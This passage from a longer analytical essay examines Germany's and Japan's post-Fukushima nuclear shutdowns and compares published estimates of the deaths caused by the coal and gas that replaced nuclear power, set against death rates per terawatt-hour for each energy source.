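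The allowances were easy to change, and a later government changed them, but the ban on new reactors was much more durable. Siemens, Germany's main reactor builder, had already merged its nuclear business into a French-led company in 2001. With no prospect of orders at home, Germany had little reason to train people to design or build reactors.

### The extension of 2010

Angela Merkel, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2005, has a doctorate in quantum chemistry. In 2006 she called it "absurd" to shut down safe plants that emit no carbon dioxide, according to Big Think. After the 2009 election she governed with the Free Democrats, who agreed with her. In late 2010 their coalition let reactors that had started up by 1980 run eight years longer and the rest fourteen years longer. It also taxed nuclear fuel to give the state part of the extra profit.

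Even this government did not propose new reactors. It described nuclear power as a "bridge" to renewable energy, so the main parties now disagreed only about how long the existing reactors should run. The extension was also vulnerable. The coalition had lost its majority in the upper house of parliament and passed the law without seeking its consent, and several states run by the opposition challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. Tens of thousands of people marched against it in Berlin.

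The extension also made Merkel personally responsible for the oldest reactors. A few of them would have closed around the time of the Fukushima accident under the 2002 law, but they were still running in March 2011 because she had allowed it.

### How three months became permanent

On March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the premiers of the states with reactors agreed to shut down the seven that had started up by 1980. An eighth, Krümmel, was already idle after a series of faults.

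The legal basis for the shutdown was weak. Parliament had passed the extension, and a chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament. The states instead used a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets supervisors shut a reactor temporarily if its condition may endanger life, health or property. Nothing about the German reactors had changed, but the government argued that a disaster in a country as technically advanced as Japan was reason enough to suspect a danger. RWE, which owned the Biblis plant, went to court, and in February 2013 judges in Hesse ruled that the order had been unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December, more than two years after parliament had withdrawn the plant's license to operate.

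The Baden-Württemberg state election on March 27, sixteen days after the accident, helped settle the matter. The Christian Democrats had governed the state since 1953, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, had campaigned for longer reactor lives. Three days before the vote, a newspaper published minutes in which the federal economics minister appeared to tell industrialists that the moratorium was connected to the coming state elections. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent and, with the Social Democrats, took over the state that had once chosen Wyhl as a reactor site. After that, any Christian Democrat who wanted to restart the old reactors had to explain how the party could do so without losing more elections.

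The moratorium had an end date but set no condition that a reactor could meet in order to restart. The government did order a safety review from its Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of engineers and scientists. In mid-May the commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been, although some of the older ones had little proven protection against a crashing aircraft. If restarting had depended on passing that review, most of the seven would have had a reasonable chance, perhaps after expensive improvements.

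Merkel also appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, whose seventeen members included bishops, a philosopher, a sociologist and the head of a chemical company, but nobody from the nuclear utilities. The commission described two views of nuclear risk. On the first, a possible catastrophe is so large and so hard to limit in space or time that people should not weigh it against ordinary benefits. On the second, people should compare nuclear power with the alternatives and choose whatever does least harm. Members disagreed about which view was right, but they agreed that Germany should phase out nuclear power, because they believed it could replace its reactors with less risky sources within a decade.

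The second argument depends on what replaces the reactors. The conclusion is plausible if the replacement is wind power, but if it is coal, someone who compares harms should keep the reactors and close the coal plants first. The commission also took the moratorium as evidence that the country could do without 8.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for good, since it had already managed for weeks. The lack of blackouts that spring was evidence that the grid could cope, but not of what fuel the other power stations were burning.

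On June 30, 2011, parliament approved the new phase-out by 513 votes to 79. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The eight idle reactors could not restart, and the other nine received fixed closing dates between 2015 and the end of 2022, so an owner could no longer keep a plant open by running it less. The environment minister announced that "there will be no clause for revision," in Big Think's translation.

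### Compensation and the last three reactors

The utilities fought over money more than over the closures. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the main part of the 2011 law but held that some owners were owed compensation for 2002 allowances they could no longer use, and for money they had invested between the extension and the moratorium, expecting their plants to run longer. It allowed no compensation for the extra years granted in 2010, because those had been a political gift. In 2017 the same court struck down the fuel tax, and the government had to repay about €6 billion. A final settlement in March 2021 gave four companies €2.4 billion. In return, the Swedish utility Vattenfall dropped an international arbitration claim for much more.

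The compensation made a return to nuclear power less likely because it removed the owners' main reason to keep fighting the closures. By then they had also planned their businesses around the closing dates, stopped ordering fuel and let experienced staff retire. The law had excused the last plants from the full safety review due in 2019.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was importing 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia and still had three reactors running. In March two ministries, both led by Greens, advised against extending the reactors' operation. They argued that new fuel would take more than a year to arrive, that the overdue safety reviews could lead to expensive repairs, and that reactors could do little to replace gas used for heating. Critics replied that a government that wanted to keep the reactors would have ordered fuel at once. In October Chancellor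 Olaf Scholz overruled his quarreling ministers and let the three reactors run on the fuel they already had until April 15, 2023, when they closed.

The public had changed its mind by then. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out, but in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent called the final closures a mistake. Public fear therefore does not explain those closures. Most people had started weighing costs and benefits again, so the taboo had weakened, but after twelve years of preparation for closure there was little a government could quickly reverse.

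### What the German closures cost

The estimate of 1,100 early deaths a year that AI Impacts cites comes from a 2019 working paper. The published version is *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022).

Nobody can observe how Germany's power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing the years before and after 2011 doesn't help much, since fuel prices, demand and the amount of wind power also changed. The economists therefore trained a machine-learning algorithm on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's output from demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They ran it once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept operating, and used the difference to estimate the effect of the phase-out.

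An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose that on a winter evening Germans need 70 gigawatts, wind and sun supply 15, and reactors supply 12. Other plants and imports must supply the remaining 43. If the closed reactors were still running, they would supply another 8, leaving 35. The data contain many hours in which other plants and imports had to supply about 35 gigawatts, so the algorithm can learn which plants ran in those hours.

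Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The closures can raise net imports by reducing exports, even if the country remains a net exporter, as Germany did in almost every year after 2011. Defenders of the phase-out often cite that export surplus. The economists estimated the emissions from the extra fuel, the resulting pollution where people live, and the deaths from that pollution.

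The cost that most people quote, about $12 billion a year with over 70 percent of it from deaths, comes from the working paper. The published range is lower, at €3 to €8 billion, or at most about $9 billion at 2019 exchange rates. Deschenes reports that the later version covers the years through 2019 and allows for the possibility that the closures sped up investment in renewables. Both changes could have lowered the total, since extra wind and solar power displaces some coal, and a rising carbon price was driving coal off the grid by 2019. Most of the cost still comes from deaths, but the total also depends on the value economists assign to a lost life, so a lower cost does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

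At the worldwide rate so far, about one meltdown for every 4,000 reactor-years, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2018 would have had one every 400 years. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, avoiding meltdowns would justify them only if an average meltdown cost at least €1.2 trillion. If they cost €8 billion a year, the figure is €3.2 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima, where three reactors melted, at 21.5 trillion yen, or about €175 billion.

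A defender of the closures can still reject the comparison, because much of Fukushima's fallout drifted out to sea, while a German accident would happen in the middle of a crowded continent. In 2011, insurance analysts in Leipzig, working for Germany's renewable-energy association, put the damage from a severe accident at about €6 trillion. If that were the average cost of a meltdown, the closures would be worth their cost. But the estimate describes something close to the worst case, and no meltdown so far has come near it. The accident rate is also uncertain, since it is based on five meltdowns, three of which happened at Fukushima within days of each other.

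#### Did the phase-out speed up wind and solar power?

The Japan Times (2023) compares Germany favorably with Japan. A boom in renewables brought the carbon-free share of German power to 58 percent in 2022, and emissions per person were 21 percent lower than in 2010. On this view, renewables were a better source of power than the reactors they replaced, and the extra coal was a temporary drawback.

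Germany's emissions fell during the phase-out, but the country would have burned less coal if it had built the same wind farms and kept its reactors. For years, it used much of its new wind and solar power to replace reactors instead of coal plants. Falling emissions could therefore show that the phase-out did little harm to the climate only if Germans would have built far fewer wind farms had the reactors stayed open.

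The phase-out may have sped up investment in renewables. Nuclear plants are cheap to run, so their owners had little reason to want subsidized competitors, and the phase-out gave investors a reason to expect demand for new capacity. But Germany had guaranteed high prices for renewable power since 2000, and renewables' share of electricity had already risen from about 6 percent that year to about 17 percent in 2010. Deschenes and his co-authors also found that coal and imports were the main replacements even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

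The climate part of the cost faces a different objection. Power stations in the European Union need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total number of permits is capped. If German coal plants emitted more, someone else in Europe had to emit less, at least until the Union began cancelling surplus permits in the 2020s. This is a good reason to discount the climate damage but not the deaths, because soot has no such cap and harms people living downwind of the plants.

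Estimates of the avoidable deaths from Germany's nuclear phase-out differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that uses hourly generation data, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of avoidable carbon dioxide equivalent emissions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons by March 2026.

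Both sets of figures work out to about 25 deaths per million tons, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how much extra coal Germany burned. WePlanet's total corresponds to about 1,000 terawatt-hours of coal power. If German reactors had kept up their 2010 output, they would have produced some 1,150 terawatt-hours more by March 2026 than they did. WePlanet's total is therefore close to what it would be if coal had replaced all the lost power. That is hard to reconcile with the growth of renewables and the finding that imports replaced a good part of the power. The true toll is more likely in the thousands than above twenty thousand.

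### Japan switches off its reactors

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors that supplied at least a quarter of its electricity. They shut down without any law requiring it. Japanese operators have to stop each reactor for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom they restart it only when the local authorities agree. After March 2011 the authorities withheld their agreement, so each reactor that went into inspection stayed off. Prime Minister Naoto Kan also asked one utility to close the Hamaoka plant, which stands where seismologists expect a large earthquake, and the utility complied. The last operating reactor stopped in May 2012.

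Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, ran from July 2012 until September 2013 because the region was short of power. Japan then had no nuclear electricity for almost two years. In September 2012 the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later, and the next government dropped the goal.

Japan set a condition, rather than a date, for restarting its reactors. Every existing reactor had to be back-fitted to meet stricter standards on tsunamis, earthquakes and the loss of power, which a new regulator issued in July 2013. The first reactor to pass, at Sendai, restarted in August 2015. Reviews took years, and some utilities decided that an old plant wasn't worth the expense. In March 2016 a judge barred two reactors at Takahama from operating, weeks after their owner had restarted them, and a higher court reversed the order a year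 later. By the end of 2023, 12 reactors had restarted and owners had decided to retire 21, including all those at Fukushima.

Japan's halt was more abrupt than Germany's but easier to reverse, because the reactors that owners kept on standby still had licenses, staff and fuel, and the government could bring them back without a new law. The government has since returned to planning new reactors.

#### What Japan burned instead

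Japan replaced its lost nuclear output mainly with gas, according to data in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019). From 2011 to 2017, Japanese plants generated 633 terawatt-hours more from gas than they would have at the 2010 rate, and 155 more from coal. Oil filled some of the gap in the first two years. The Japan Times, however, writes that Japan made up most of the difference with coal.

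Kharecha and Sato, climate scientists at Columbia University, estimate that coal power in Japan causes 12 early deaths per terawatt-hour and gas power 0.77. At those rates, the additional coal caused about 1,860 early deaths over the seven years and the additional gas about 490, a total of roughly 2,350, or a little over 300 a year. They say this type of calculation probably gives too low a figure because it leaves out oil.

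The working paper's estimate of 1,100 deaths a year in Germany is more than three times the estimate for Japan, even though Germany has a smaller population and lost far less nuclear output. Coal replaced a larger share of the lost output in Germany, which explains much of the difference, though the two estimates use different methods.

### Higher prices and colder homes

Besides adding to air pollution, the Japanese shutdown could kill by making electricity more expensive. Imported fuel cost more than running the reactors, so utilities raised their prices and people used less electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined whether this led to deaths.

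Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on reactors, and the accident caused these increases suddenly, for reasons unrelated to local health. This let the economists compare how deaths responded to the weather as prices rose by different amounts. Households that faced higher prices used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The working paper attributes about 1,280 deaths to higher prices from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, equivalent to about 1,100 a year nationwide.

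The working paper concluded that the decision to stop the reactors had killed more people than the accident. It compared its estimate of 1,280 deaths from the shutdown with about 1,230 that a newspaper had linked to the evacuation, a difference of about 50 before any scaling up to the whole country. The version in the Journal of Health Economics, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), has a more cautious title, and its abstract no longer makes the claim.

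A larger difficulty is that the shutdown may have caused only part of the price increase. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) attributes about 45 percent of the increase to changes in the utilities' basic rates, 35 percent to a surcharge for the cost of imported fuel, and 20 percent to a renewable-energy surcharge. He and Tanaka think it highly unlikely that the accident affected either surcharge. If they are right, and if deaths rise in step with prices, the shutdown caused about 500 of the 1,100 deaths a year. That may be too low, since Japan was importing more fuel because its reactors were off.

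### Saving electricity in hot summers

He and Tanaka studied the Japanese government's requests to save electricity. The government set savings targets each summer from 2011 to 2015 because it feared blackouts when air-conditioning use was high. The 2011 target for the Tokyo region was 15 percent. Officials told households to use fans where possible and to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. In the Tokyo area and the region to its north, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

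The targets varied mainly with how much a region had depended on reactors. The target averaged 10 percent around Osaka, where reactors had supplied 51 percent of the power, and 3.4 percent around Nagoya, where they had supplied 9 percent. Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. He and Tanaka used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the earthquake and tsunami hit hardest. For each prefecture, they compared unusually hot or cold months with normal ones, and tested whether extreme weather killed more people where the target was higher.

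Deaths rose, almost entirely among people over 65. At the average electricity-saving target of 8.2 percent, each additional day above 30°C caused 0.25 deaths per 100,000 people, up from 0.09. These temperatures are averages over day and night, so a 30°C day is very hot. He and Tanaka estimate 7,710 early deaths a year, about 60 percent of them in summer.

They also tested other explanations. The number of doctors and nurses did not change with the targets, and neither did air pollution, though the pollution estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. They randomly shuffled the targets among places and months 1,000 times, and fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled estimates were as large as the real one. Ambulance trips for heatstroke rose more on hot days where targets were higher, which fits with people having turned off their air conditioning.

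The total is less certain than the direction of the effect. He and Tanaka emphasize extremely hot days, but Japan has only about three days a year above 30°C, against 55 between 25 and 30°C. Multiplying their estimates for the elderly by the number of days in each range puts about nine tenths of the summer deaths on the 25–30°C days, so a small error in the estimate for those days would change the total by thousands.

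The timing also fits the finding poorly, because the effect on the elderly was largest from 2013 to 2015, after the worst shortages had passed. People may have kept saving electricity out of habit, or something else may have been changing in the same regions. Doctors recorded about 1,700 heatstroke deaths in the very hot summer of 2010, but no more than about 1,100 a year from 2011 to 2015. This counts less against the finding than it may seem to, because heat kills mostly by straining the heart and lungs, and heart and lung deaths make up about 70 percent of the added deaths that He and Tanaka found.

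Their result seems to conflict with that of Neidell and colleagues, who found that higher prices killed people in winter but not in summer. He and Tanaka reply that prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in summer electricity use, and that appeals, publicity and social pressure explain the rest. A study of prices alone would miss most of the effect. Their estimate of 7,710 deaths includes those caused by higher prices, so adding the 1,100 would be double counting.

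These deaths came from both the shutdown and the way the government managed it, and He and Tanaka's design cannot separate the two effects. Japan was short of power without its reactors, but the government did not have to discourage elderly people from using air conditioning. It could have exempted them, or charged large users more at peak hours. The earthquake had also knocked out some coal, oil and gas plants, so the Tokyo region would have had to save electricity in 2011 even with its other reactors running.

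### The evacuation and the radiation

On the evening of the accident, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the Fukushima plant to leave, and by the next evening it had extended the zone to 20 kilometres. About 160,000 people eventually left their homes, some by choice. Hospitals and nursing homes evacuated in a hurry, and around 50 patients died during the journey or soon after, some from cold and dehydration. Others died over the following years from the strain of moving repeatedly, from interrupted medical care and from suicide.

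Fukushima Prefecture has officially recognized more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths". Local panels decide which deaths qualify families for a payment, and the total includes people whom the tsunami made homeless. But a comparison with neighboring Miyagi suggests that the nuclear evacuation added substantially to the number of these deaths in Fukushima. The tsunami killed more than 10,000 people in Miyagi and about 1,600 in Fukushima, yet Miyagi has recognized fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths.

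World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019) quotes Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power, who blames about 2,000 deaths on a "panicked over-evacuation". Many of the 2,300 people who died would probably have lived if officials had let them stay indoors or had moved hospital patients more slowly, but not all of them, since some evacuation was sensible when nobody knew how much radiation the plant would release. Opponents of nuclear power can argue that the accident caused these deaths because reactor accidents make evacuation unavoidable, while supporters can blame excessive fear of small radiation doses.

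Radiation itself has killed very few people so far. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one plant worker's death from lung cancer. United Nations scientists do not expect a detectable rise in cancer among the public. The linear no-threshold model still predicts some deaths, and a 2012 Stanford study that applied it estimated 130 worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

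| Cause of death in Japan | Estimated deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and displacement, Fukushima Prefecture | more than 2,300 in total | since 2011 |
| Radiation | 1 recognized; 130 predicted worldwide | lifetime for the prediction |
| Added coal and gas, at the rates of Kharecha and Sato | about 2,350 in total | 2011–2017 |
| Higher electricity prices, Neidell and colleagues | about 1,100 a year | 2011–2014 |
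| Energy saving, including higher prices, He and Tanaka | about 7,710 a year | 2011–2015 |

Radiation was the smallest danger on any of these estimates. How the shutdown's death toll compares with the evacuation's depends mostly on the last row. Even if He and Tanaka's total is five times too high, the true figure is more than 7,000 deaths over five years. Without their total, pollution and higher prices account for perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 deaths, depending on how much of the price increase the shutdown caused. That is still more than the evacuation caused, but not by a wide margin.

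### Closing coal plants instead

Kharecha and Sato also asked what would have happened if Japan and Germany had cut coal power after 2011 by as much as they cut nuclear power. For each year, they multiplied the fall in nuclear output since 2010 by the difference between coal's and nuclear power's deaths per terawatt-hour. They used 12 deaths for coal in Japan, 14 for coal in Germany, and a far lower figure for nuclear power that includes deaths from accidents. They estimated that the two countries together could have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions from 2011 to 2017.

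Their uncertainty range for the death rates, from 50 percent below the central value to 30 percent above it, puts the total between about 14,000 and 36,000. They assume constant rates, although cleaner plants would lower them. The rates would be higher if, as newer research suggests, fine particles are deadlier than scientists had thought.

The figure of 28,000 compares what the two governments did with the best thing they could have done, so people who quote it as the number that the closures killed are misreading it. Most of the 28,000 comes from Japan, which lost far more nuclear power, and there the comparison is unrealistic. Japan generated about as much electricity from coal as from reactors in 2010, so the scenario has it keeping every reactor, including those the tsunami wrecked, and closing nearly all its coal plants within three years. Left to themselves, utilities with working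 reactors would first have cut back on oil and imported gas, which cost them more than coal. The roughly 2,350 deaths from the extra coal and gas that Japan did burn are a better measure of how much harm the shutdown caused through pollution.

The scenario is much closer to a real choice for Germany, which had working reactors and a great deal of coal power and closed the reactors first. In 2019 Kharecha and Sato calculated that Germany could still prevent 16,000 deaths by 2035 if it reduced coal instead of closing its remaining reactors.

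Emissions in both countries peaked in 2013 and then fell. State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University site, attributes the decline to record growth in renewable power and to lower or steady energy use. In Japan, though, some of that lower use came from older people leaving the air conditioning off in hot rooms.

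## Counting the deaths from reactors not built or closed early

Economists who studied the German and Japanese closures could start from reactors that had existed. Reactors that were never built have no output to observe, so estimates of the wider death toll multiply the missing electricity by a general rate of deaths per terawatt-hour. This rate is the number of people who die from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour a source supplies. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

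The most widely quoted death rates come from *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, an Our World in Data article by Hannah Ritchie.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | European estimates from 2007 |
| Oil | 18.4 | European estimates from 2007 |
| Gas | 2.8 | European estimates from 2007 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |
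| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, divided by output since 1965 |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, 1990–2013 |

Most of these numbers in the Our World in Data (2026) dataset still come from the same two papers, so the coal figure is almost twenty years old.

### How researchers arrive at the rates

Accident deaths are the simpler part to estimate, because researchers can count them. For wind and solar power, the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues searched academic databases and news reports for accidents that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They used only reports in English or translated into it. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a water tank that burst during a test at a solar factory. The differences in accident deaths between wind, nuclear and solar power are too small to mean anything.

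A single disaster can dominate this kind of rate. Hydropower accidents have killed about 176,000 people since 1965, and some 171,000 of them died when the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975. Without Banqiao, hydropower would be about as safe as wind.

To estimate pollution deaths, researchers model where a plant's smoke goes and how much of it people breathe. They then apply a dose-response curve, which gives the rise in the death rate for each extra unit of pollution.

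Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, did this for 480 American coal plants. They tracked the fine particles that form from each plant's sulphur dioxide and compared people's exposure with death records from Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65. Each additional microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air went with about 1.25 percent more deaths. That gives a simple formula:

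deaths from coal = all deaths × (1 − 1/1.0125^x)

Here x is the exposure in micrograms per cubic metre. The national average in 1999 was 2.34, at which the formula attributes about 2.9 percent of deaths to coal. About 1.75 million Medicare patients die each year, so this gives roughly 50,000 deaths from coal a year. The full calculation, by postal district, gives an average of over 43,000 a year from 1999 to 2007 and a total of 460,000 from 1999 to 2020.

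That total could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction. Earlier studies' curves relating exposure to deaths, which treat coal particles as no more harmful than other particles, give 200,000 to 240,000 deaths. When Henneman and colleagues corrected their exposure estimates using measurements of airborne sulphate, they got 790,000.

People who live downwind of coal plants might die earlier for reasons other than coal pollution. The researchers calculated that even a fairly weak hidden factor, one associated with 12.5 percent more deaths and 12.5 percent more exposure, could explain the whole result. Better evidence comes from following the same places over time, which shows that death rates fell most where coal particles fell most. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* uses the retirement of American coal plants to avoid distortions that can arise when wealthier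 and healthier people move to cleaner areas or when weather affects both pollution and health. It is well established that coal smoke kills large numbers of people, but the number of deaths per terawatt-hour is much less certain.

The curve also has no threshold, much like the linear no-threshold model for radiation. Many supporters of nuclear power reject that model but cite coal deaths, so they need a reason for treating the two differently. A fairly good reason is that epidemiologists can detect the effect of soot at the levels people breathe every day, while nobody has clearly detected cancers from radiation doses as small as those most Europeans received from Chernobyl.

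### Which accident deaths are in the nuclear rate

Ritchie's nuclear rate is 2,747 deaths divided by 96,876 terawatt-hours. Chernobyl accounts for 433 of those deaths, including 30 people who died in the explosion or soon afterwards from radiation sickness, 19 who survived the sickness and died later, and several hundred members of the public, many of whom had consumed contaminated milk and food.

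Other counts of the Chernobyl deaths vary widely. A United Nations scientific committee conclusively attributed only 43 deaths by 2006 to the accident's radiation. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, expected up to 4,000 deaths eventually among the most exposed people. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues applied a linear model to all of Europe and predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000.

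Even if Chernobyl killed 38,000 people, nuclear power would have caused about 0.4 deaths per terawatt-hour, a seventh of the rate for gas. Chernobyl would have had to kill about 270,000 people for the two rates to match.

The other 2,314 deaths are from Fukushima, and almost all resulted from evacuation and displacement. AI Impacts doubts that they belong in the rate unless staying would have killed more people. Excluding them would reduce the rate from 0.03 to less than 0.005, which makes no practical difference to a comparison with coal.

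The rate leaves out deaths in uranium mining and ordinary accidents at nuclear plants. An older estimate that includes occupational accidents and predicted cancers is 0.074.

### One reactor for one year

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 1 × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. With the rates rounded, the same electricity causes these deaths:

- Coal, at 25 per terawatt-hour: about 197 a year.
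- Gas, at 3 per terawatt-hour: about 24 a year.
- Nuclear, at 0.03 per terawatt-hour: about one every four years.

The coal figure is for European plants two decades ago. Modern plants have scrubbers, which remove most of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Henneman and colleagues estimate that deaths caused by the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania fell from 640 a year to 80 after its owners installed scrubbers in 2009 and 2010.

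*Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes to Meet New US PM2.5 Standards* (Rasel, Cohan and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 American coal facilities. Their emissions in 2023 included 485 million tons of carbon dioxide and caused about 1,170 deaths among people over 65. Coal plants emit roughly a million tons of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour, so these facilities generated about 485 terawatt-hours and caused about 2.4 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, coal power equal to one reactor's output causes about 19 deaths a year, a tenth of the usual figure.

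National totals show the same fall. American coal plants generated almost 2,000 terawatt-hours a year between 1999 and 2007 and caused about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. In 2020 they generated about 770 terawatt-hours and caused 1,600 deaths, or about 2 per terawatt-hour.

The modern coal rate is probably too low. It covers only people over 65 and only the particles that form from sulphur dioxide, and the method may underestimate exposure in recent years. It also doesn't show that modern coal is as safe as gas, because the gas rate comes from the same 2007 paper as the old coal rate and covers all ages. Scrubbers don't remove carbon dioxide, and none of these rates include deaths from climate change.

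Elsewhere the toll is much higher than 25. The 2007 rates imply that the world's fossil-fuel power stations cause 280,000 deaths a year, but Ritchie notes that newer studies suggest 1.1 to 2.55 million. Scaling up the coal rate to match gives 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about 730 to 1,770 a year for one reactor's worth of coal power. The method is crude because it raises the rates for coal, oil and gas by the same factor, and the upper end depends on a study that estimates far more deaths than most.

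Some increase over the European rate is still reasonable. A reactor saves far more lives in northern India than in Pennsylvania. *Global site-specific health impacts of fossil energy, steel mills, oil refineries and cement plants* explains that India and Indonesia have dense populations and weakly enforced pollution laws. China has cut emissions sharply since 2012, but many people there live near the plants, and winter winds often fail to clear the smoke.

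### Deaths that reactors have already prevented

The best-known estimate is that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated this in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* by assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity that reactors produced in those years. Both were climate scientists at NASA, and Kharecha later co-wrote the study of Japan and Germany.

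They replaced each of 441 reactors with coal or gas. Reactors that ran at more than 65 percent of capacity were replaced with coal, because coal plants also run most of the time, and the rest with gas. Coal made up 95 percent of the replacement. They then applied death rates per terawatt-hour of 28.7 for coal (an average of hard coal and the dirtier brown coal), 77 for coal in China, and 2.8 for gas, and subtracted the deaths from nuclear power.

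The rates are uncertain by a factor of four in each direction, so the true total could be under half a million or over seven million. The estimate for Germany alone is 117,000, with a range of 29,000 to 470,000.

Kharecha and Hansen calculate that nuclear power itself caused 4,900 deaths over the same period. They suspect this estimate is up to a hundred times too high, because it relies on the linear no-threshold model. Even if the estimate is right, reactors prevented about 370 times as many deaths as they caused.

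Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether coal or gas would have replaced the reactors. If gas had replaced all of them, the estimate of 1.84 million deaths would fall to a little under 200,000. Kharecha and Hansen reply that the efficient gas plants that could have replaced them became available only in the early 1990s, after utilities had built most of the world's reactors. This is persuasive for the 1970s and 1980s, but less so for their figure of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009, since by then a country without reactors could have switched some of its coal power to gas, as the United States and Britain did.

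Sovacool and other critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of choosing the worst estimates for coal and of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. The two deny both charges in their *Response to comment* (2013). They are plainly right about the first, because they used a middle value and reported the range. The second charge is stronger for the future than for the past. Renewables other than dams supplied 2 percent of the world's electricity in the 2000s, so they could hardly have replaced the reactors that existed then.

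The best estimate for today's grid comes from simulating individual power plants. *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk* (Freese, Chossiere and colleagues, 2023) modeled which American plants would run more if every reactor closed, and where their pollution would go. In the simulation, a mixture of coal, gas and oil replaced the reactors, and the added fine particles and ozone caused 5,200 more deaths a year. American reactors produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so this is about 6.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, or 51 a year per reactor. AI Impacts, using the standard rates, had estimated that shifting that much electricity to nuclear power would save 20,000 lives a year if it replaced coal and 2,000 if it replaced gas.

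Freese and colleagues found fewer deaths when they assumed more renewable power on the grid. They also estimated that the extra carbon dioxide would cause about ten times as many deaths over the rest of the century as the air pollution, though this number depends on how well people adapt to heat.

### What happened when five reactors stopped in Tennessee

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that ran the country's largest power system, shut down all five of its working reactors. The three at Browns Ferry stopped in March and the two at Sequoyah in August, and all five stayed shut for years.

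Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, a working paper that Nature Energy published in revised form in 2017, used the shutdown to test what replaces nuclear power. He found that the utility's coal plants replaced every megawatt-hour the reactors stopped producing. Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line* gives the example of the Paradise plant in Kentucky, which generated more power and polluted more.

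Some coal plants increased their output much more than others. Severnini sorted the surrounding counties by the size of the increase and compared babies born in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. The control group was counties where coal plants' output had hardly changed. In the most affected counties, airborne particles rose from the 40s to the 50s, in micrograms per cubic metre, and average birth weight fell by 134 grams, about 4 percent of a typical newborn's weight. Lower birth weight is associated with worse health later in life. Where particles rose by a similar amount but stayed below 50 micrograms, he found no statistically significant effect. All of these levels were within the legal limit of 75.

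This is unusually direct evidence, since the reactors stopped suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the health of local mothers. But it comes from one particular place, where a drought had reduced the output of the utility's dams and left coal as almost the only replacement. The study also measured birth weight, not deaths, so it cannot provide a death toll.

Severnini attributes the shutdown to the closer scrutiny that followed Three Mile Island. Closing the reactors may have been right despite this harm. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and a contractor's review concluded that operators could not safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. If the regulator made a mistake, it was considering only the reactors and not the coal plants that would replace them.

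### Deaths forgone because reactors were never built

The largest estimates are for reactors that were never built. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, compared the actual history of nuclear power with two hypothetical ones.

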